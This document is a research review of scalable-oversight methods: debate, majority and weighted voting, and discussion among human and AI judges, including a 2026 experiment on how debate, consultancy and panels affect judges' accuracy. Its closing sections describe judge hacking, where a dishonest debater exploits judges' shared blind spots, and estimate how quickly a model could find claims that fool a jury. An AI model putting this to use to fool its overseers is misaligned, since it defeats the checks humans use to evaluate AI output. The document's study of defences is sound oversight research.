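The evidence for debate is strongest when the judge lacks facts that a debater can show them, such as a line in a story. When the judge already has the facts, the debaters must be better than the judge at finding errors, and the judge must be able to check what they find. The May 2026 study met both conditions in three pairings. Jiang and colleagues' judges may not have met the second, because a weak judge can't easily check either side of an argument about graduate-level science.

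The error must also be something a debater can point to. A critic could help Ben by giving him an input that makes a tidy program crash, since he can run the program himself. A critic could show a client that a precedent in a model's legal advice doesn't exist. But advice to sue a business partner may be bad because it gives slightly too much weight to each of twenty considerations. No single step is clearly false, so the critic has no specific error to show the judge. The theory provides a way to reject an argument whose conclusion depends on many small judgements all being right, but the client still wouldn't know whether to sue.

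## Voting and discussion among several judges

A debate can end on a step that one judge misreads and another doesn't. UK AISI asks whether training improves when developers pool the verdicts of several judges, or when the judges discuss an output before rating it. Pooling cancels errors that the judges don't share, while discussion can make each judge more or less accurate.

### What a vote can correct

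The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority voting in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the first and simplest jury theorem. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each person has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

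With judges who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of 5, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. The figure for five judges is the chance that at least three are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) points out that, by the same theorem, if the judges are even slightly worse than chance, the accuracy of their majority falls towards zero as the group grows. A majority of 25 judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only 15% of the time.

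Real judges are usually better than chance on some outputs and worse on others. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on 70% of programs, but 40% of the time on the other 30%, where a tidy layout misleads most people.

| Number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.3% |
| 9 | 76.6% |
| 25 | 74.6% |
| 101 | 70.6% |

As the panel grows, voting soon removes almost all the mistakes on the first group of programs, but it makes the panel wrong more often on the second group. Accuracy is highest with nine judges and falls towards 70% for very large panels.

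The ten students who judged programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment show how little a panel can gain when its errors overlap. The truth accounts for about 0.24 of the 0.63 correlation between their verdicts, which leaves a correlation between two judges' errors of about

(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51

Ten such judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, according to the formula for overlapping labels. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1/0.51, or about two.

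Even when judges' errors are independent, a developer who can collect five verdicts may do better to get one on each of five outputs than to take a majority vote on a single output. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the five separate verdicts carry about 0.15 bits of information in total, while the majority verdict carries 0.10. Training averages over many outputs, so it can remove random errors without a vote. A vote is more useful when a lot depends on a single verdict, such as who won a debate about a large code change.

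A developer can also require more than a bare majority. *When Consensus Acquits* describes a rule from the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law, that requires a majority of one to acquit a defendant but two to convict. In training, approving a faulty output may do more harm than rejecting a good one. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will approve 84% of good outputs and 16% of faulty ones by simple majority. If approval takes four votes, they will approve 53% of good outputs and only 3% of faulty ones.

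Such rules can give judges a reason to vote against their own impression. A judge's vote matters only when it changes the result, which under the four-vote rule happens only when exactly three of the other four approve. If good and faulty outputs are equally common, a judge who has a bad impression but takes this into account should still think the output is 70% likely to be good. A judge who wants the panel to be right would then approve it. *When Consensus Acquits* cites two papers from the 1990s on when voters do best to vote for what they believe.

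### Weighting better judges more heavily

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first judge alone.

The best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is the logarithm of the odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives the first judge a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each. When the first disagrees with both of the others, the weighted vote follows the first, who is right in 80% of such cases. Six judges who are each right 60% of the time would all have to agree to outvote the first judge.

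The formula gives zero weight to a judge who is guessing and a negative weight to one who is usually wrong. It can also give different weights to verdicts from the same judge. Hugo is right 90% of the time when he is sure and 50% when he isn't, so his sure verdicts get a weight of 2.20 and his unsure ones get zero.

The weights are right only if the judges' errors are independent. If the two weaker judges always make the same mistakes, they should share a single weight of 0.41. The developer also needs questions with known answers to estimate each judge's accuracy. Estimating accuracy from how often the judges agree, as Huang and colleagues did, gives a low weight to a judge who finds bugs that everyone else misses.

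### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to use in groups, and recent studies have measured how much their errors overlap. On LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of identical Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 within panels of identical MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to barely more than one independent judge, and at 0.68 to about one and a half.

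Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off from the panels' actual accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points. Predictions that accounted for the measured correlation between errors were typically off by less than 1 point. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

Judges with different designs may still fail on the same outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers counted disagreement with human ratings as error, so noise in the ratings may explain part of the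 overlap. It may also be partly because most of these AI judges gave lower scores than people did on several benchmarks.

Small panels have little to gain. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed every possible panel of three from their five best small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The judges could see the reference answer, so their task was easier than judging a stronger model's work.

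*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) looked for patterns in its AI panel's failures and found that the panel became less reliable at checking whether answers were faithful to their sources as the answers grew longer and more complex. Adding judges who also struggle with long answers won't solve this.

### When the more confident judge should win

Two people who disagree can compare how sure they are. *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami et al., 2010) studied pairs who had to say which of two brief displays contained a slightly stronger pattern. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked and chose a joint answer.

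In the model that best fitted their choices, each person tells the other how strong their impression is compared with their own usual uncertainty, and the pair follows the stronger impression. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, then

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The pair does better than its better member only if

s₂ > (√2 − 1) × s₁ ≈ 0.41 × s₁

Two people with sensitivities of 2 and 1 reach 2.12 as a pair. If their sensitivities are 2 and 0.5, the pair reaches only 1.77, so the better member should have decided alone. This happens because the pair treats both members' confidence as equally informative. A pair that knew how far to trust each member could reach √(s₁² + s₂²), which is 2.06 in the second case.

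The experimental results matched the model. Pairs did better than their better member when the two had similar ability, and did worse than that member when their abilities were very different. A developer who pairs a programmer with someone who can barely read code should therefore not let the more confident one decide without first putting both people's confidence on a common scale.

The more confident person can also be wrong because the question is misleading. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) had people answer alone, then put them in artificial pairs and took the more confident answer on each item. These answers were more accurate than the better member's on items that most people got right, but less accurate than either member's on items that most people got wrong, because people were most confident in the popular answer.

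The two studies are compatible. A judge's strong impression of a faint visual pattern usually comes from better evidence, but a strong impression about a misleading question may come from a widespread belief. Training a model against a panel makes the misleading case more likely, because it rewards wrong answers that most judges find convincing.

The "surprisingly popular" rule (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. It can find the right answer even when most people are wrong.

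Take one of their questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 60% of people say yes and expect 80% of others to agree. The 40% who say no know that the question catches people out, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%

Only 60% actually say yes, so "no" wins, with 40% against a predicted 24%.

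For AI output, the rule could help if some judges notice a bug and realise that most people will miss it, but not if nobody notices it. The rule can also pick a false claim that more judges believe than the group expects. For example, if 10% of judges believe a false claim about a drug and the group expects 5% to, that claim is surprisingly popular.

### What people exchange when they talk

Two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether people making numerical estimates should influence one another. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as Switzerland's population density and crime numbers. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but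 the group's average did not become more accurate.

Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an estimate for each. The average of four group estimates was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

The results differed partly because Lorenz's participants saw only one another's numbers, while those in Buenos Aires could also give reasons. Someone who remembered that a tower has about a hundred floors could correct four people who were picturing a smaller one. The Buenos Aires groups also didn't hear one another, so an error that one group accepted didn't spread to the rest.

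A simple calculation shows how a few groups can beat a crowd. Suppose people's estimates are too low by 100 on average, with a random error of about 200 on top. Averaging thousands of estimates removes the random part and leaves an error of 100. Suppose that discussion cuts the shared error to 30 and the random error of each group to 100. The typical error of four groups' average is then

√(30² + (100/√4)²) ≈ 58

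If people only move towards the average of the numbers they see, the shared error stays at 100, but the spread shrinks, which makes the estimate look more certain.

A developer could follow the same order by collecting private verdicts, letting small groups discuss them, and combining the groups' answers. But neither experiment included an expert trying to mislead the group, and verdicts such as "safe" or "unsafe" can't be averaged the way estimates can.

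Discussion can also help people decide what a model ought to do. In the STELA project, Bergman and colleagues (2024) held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about what AI language models should and shouldn't say. Talking through examples of model output brought out concerns and reasons that a choice between two answers would not have revealed. This can help a developer write better rules, but the project did not measure whether discussion makes judges more accurate, because the questions had no agreed right answers.

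### An experiment with debate, votes and discussion

The most direct evidence about panels judging AI arguments comes from an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They analysed the decisions of 507 people recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each topic, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair.

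Participants first stated their general beliefs about the topic, such as whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims, for example that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it only funded research and gave up. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, followed a debate or a consultancy, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Debates had three rounds. The consultant argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others.

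| Condition | Right before | Right after | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, among people who later talked to other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Debate, among people who later talked to two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | No |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
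| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

(In the related-claim condition, the test compares the final score with chance, because the questions before and after were different.)

The changes of mind are more informative than the totals. After a debate, 35% of the people who started with the wrong claim switched to the right one, and 11% of those who started with the right claim switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so people followed a consultant to a false claim about as readily as to a true one. But the final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only 9 points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

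The results also don't show that hearing one claim debated corrects people's beliefs about a related claim. Their score on the related claim wasn't significantly above 50%. It was about the same as their score on the debated claim, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

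### How much the vote added

Carro and colleagues calculated the votes after the experiment by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combining their answers. The weighted vote had the highest final score of any human condition, but in both votes the "before" and "after" figures mainly measure the effect of the debate.

A fairer test of voting compares groups with individuals at the same stage. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 63% by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore added about four points, and 72 groups are too few to confirm a gain of that size. Before the debate, individuals were right slightly less than half the time and groups only 43% of the time, and this lower starting point made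 the groups' rise look larger.

Weighting votes by confidence changed the score by two groups out of 72, which is little evidence that it beats a simple majority. Confidence worked better as a filter. When the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, individual accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. A cut-off of 85 raised accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. The remaining verdicts may have concerned easier claims, so a model trained on them alone might learn little about the harder ones.

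People who were less confident before the debate improved by about 4 points more than the others, but this could be due to chance.

Wrong general beliefs were harder to overcome by voting. After a debate, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among individuals who started with a wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with the right one. When most of a group of three had the wrong general belief, majority accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%. None of these changes was significant after correction for the number of tests, but since majority accuracy stayed below 50%, a panel with a shared misconception may remain wrong more often than right even after a helpful debate.

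Discussion did not significantly change judges' accuracy, but it made them more confident. People talked online in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes and then answered again without having to agree. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who talked to two AI judges went from 54.3% to 57.1% and also became more confident. A developer who wants to weight verdicts by confidence should therefore ask judges how confident they are before they talk.

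This is consistent with the result from Buenos Aires. Carro and colleagues' participants had already read the best arguments on both sides before they talked, so other people had less to add. The researchers also scored each person's answer after the discussion, whereas Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of several groups.

The claims were fairly simple, and no expert in the ten fields checked them. One general statement that the researchers count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A careful judge might reasonably dispute that, and the researchers would count the judge's answer as a mistake.

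### AI panels and conformity

The same study tested AI models as judges, with far less consistent results. When the models judged with their own knowledge, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell significantly after consultancy, from 84% to 77%, and its fall after debate, from 85% to 79%, was not quite significant. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one of them, Gemma, fell from 72% to 48%. These small models tended to favour whichever side spoke first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true claim came first and 42% when it came second. A panel of Llama copies would share this bias, but the developer could cancel much of it by reversing the order for half of them.

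The models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so for the panel experiments Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to hold a true or a false general belief. Judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. Before the debate, the judges' specific answers matched their assigned beliefs 87% of the time.

Most panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies voted for the belief assigned to most of their members. After the debate, panels of three were right 95.5% of the time when most members had the true belief and 12.1% of the time when most had the false one. Their overall accuracy was 50.5% before the debate and 53.8% after it, and panels of seven reached 56.3%. Neither the debate nor the four extra judges made a significant difference.

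Discussion produced the following changes.

| Panel | After debate | After discussion | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% | Yes |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% | No |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% | No |
| Three varied judges, free to disagree | 59.5% | 63.1% | No |
| Seven varied judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% | Yes |

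Pressure to conform can explain the damage from requiring agreement. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time when it was free to disagree and 54% when the panel had to agree. Judges in the majority changed theirs 8% and 5% of the time. (A few panels never agreed, and the researchers counted those as wrong.)

In a panel of copies of the same judge, a lone dissenter gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that false claims may have been more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. The pattern reversed with seven varied judges. Those in the minority gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and this reversal was statistically significant.

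Variety seems to help discussion, but the experiment doesn't show what kind of variety matters. The varied panels used up to five models and also gave each judge a different demographic description. They were more accurate to begin with, partly because some of their models followed the false beliefs less closely. The seven varied judges were right 61.3% of the time before the debate and lost 3 points after it, so part of the 6-point gain from discussion only made up for that loss. The researchers did not test voting by varied panels, which would have matched Condorcet's theorem most closely.

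Stated confidence was also misleading in these panels. AI judges with a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a confident verdict was mostly a sign that the judge was following its assigned belief. Real models may acquire false beliefs in other ways, but a developer would still have to check that confident answers are more often correct on the questions a panel is likely to get wrong.

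### The case for juries

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that juries could protect debate against judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows how a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and proposes diverse juries to limit this. A debater who has learned to use one judge's blind spot would also have to fool most of the others. The paper also warns that if jurors share biases, enlarging the jury will not correct the majority's error.

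The argument depends first on judges having different blind spots. The evidence from AI judges is discouraging, since even models with different designs make the same mistakes. There is less evidence about people. Wen and colleagues' judges shared much of their error, but they had similar training. More encouragingly, the three-person votes did about as well as votes by independent judges would have, although 72 groups are too few to rule out a good deal of overlap.

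Most of the jurors must also be right about the question. In the groups with a wrong general belief, most members were not right even after a debate. Choosing jurors from different countries or professions won't help if they all learned the same misconception at school. A developer would have to test candidates on questions with known answers and choose people who make different mistakes.

The hardest premise to test is that the model can't find a claim that fools a majority. Suppose five judges have independent blind spots, each covering 10% of possible claims. A random claim then fools at least three of the five 0.9% of the time. A model that tries claims at random has an even chance of fooling a single judge after 7 attempts and a majority after about 81. Using five judges makes exploitation much slower, but a model can make far more than 81 attempts during training. Exploitation would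 be impossible only if no claim fell into the blind spots of three or more judges.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly argues that even if judges are wrong on only a small share of the questions people normally ask, trained debaters steer towards those questions. The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human answer on a limited share of questions, so that an argument has to survive those changes to win. In theory, with unlimited debaters, this leaves only arguments that don't depend on any small set of human answers being right. Someone still has to set the limit, and a reply to the post suggests estimating the judges' error rate by giving some of the questions to more expert teams with more time.

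Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed claims and did not train them against a jury, so the experiment does not show how well a jury holds up when a model learns to exploit its weaknesses. Earlier experiments with AI judges gave mixed results on whether errors that fool one judge also fool judges from other developers. Zhou's model learned errors that judges from other developers also accepted, but errors that fooled Wang's weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a judge from another developer.

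Judges can also differ in what they look at. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a fixed AI judge saw only parts of an image. Combining its verdicts on different random parts resisted judge hacking almost as well as debate did. A developer could similarly ask one person to run a program, another to compare it with the request, and a third to try unusual inputs.
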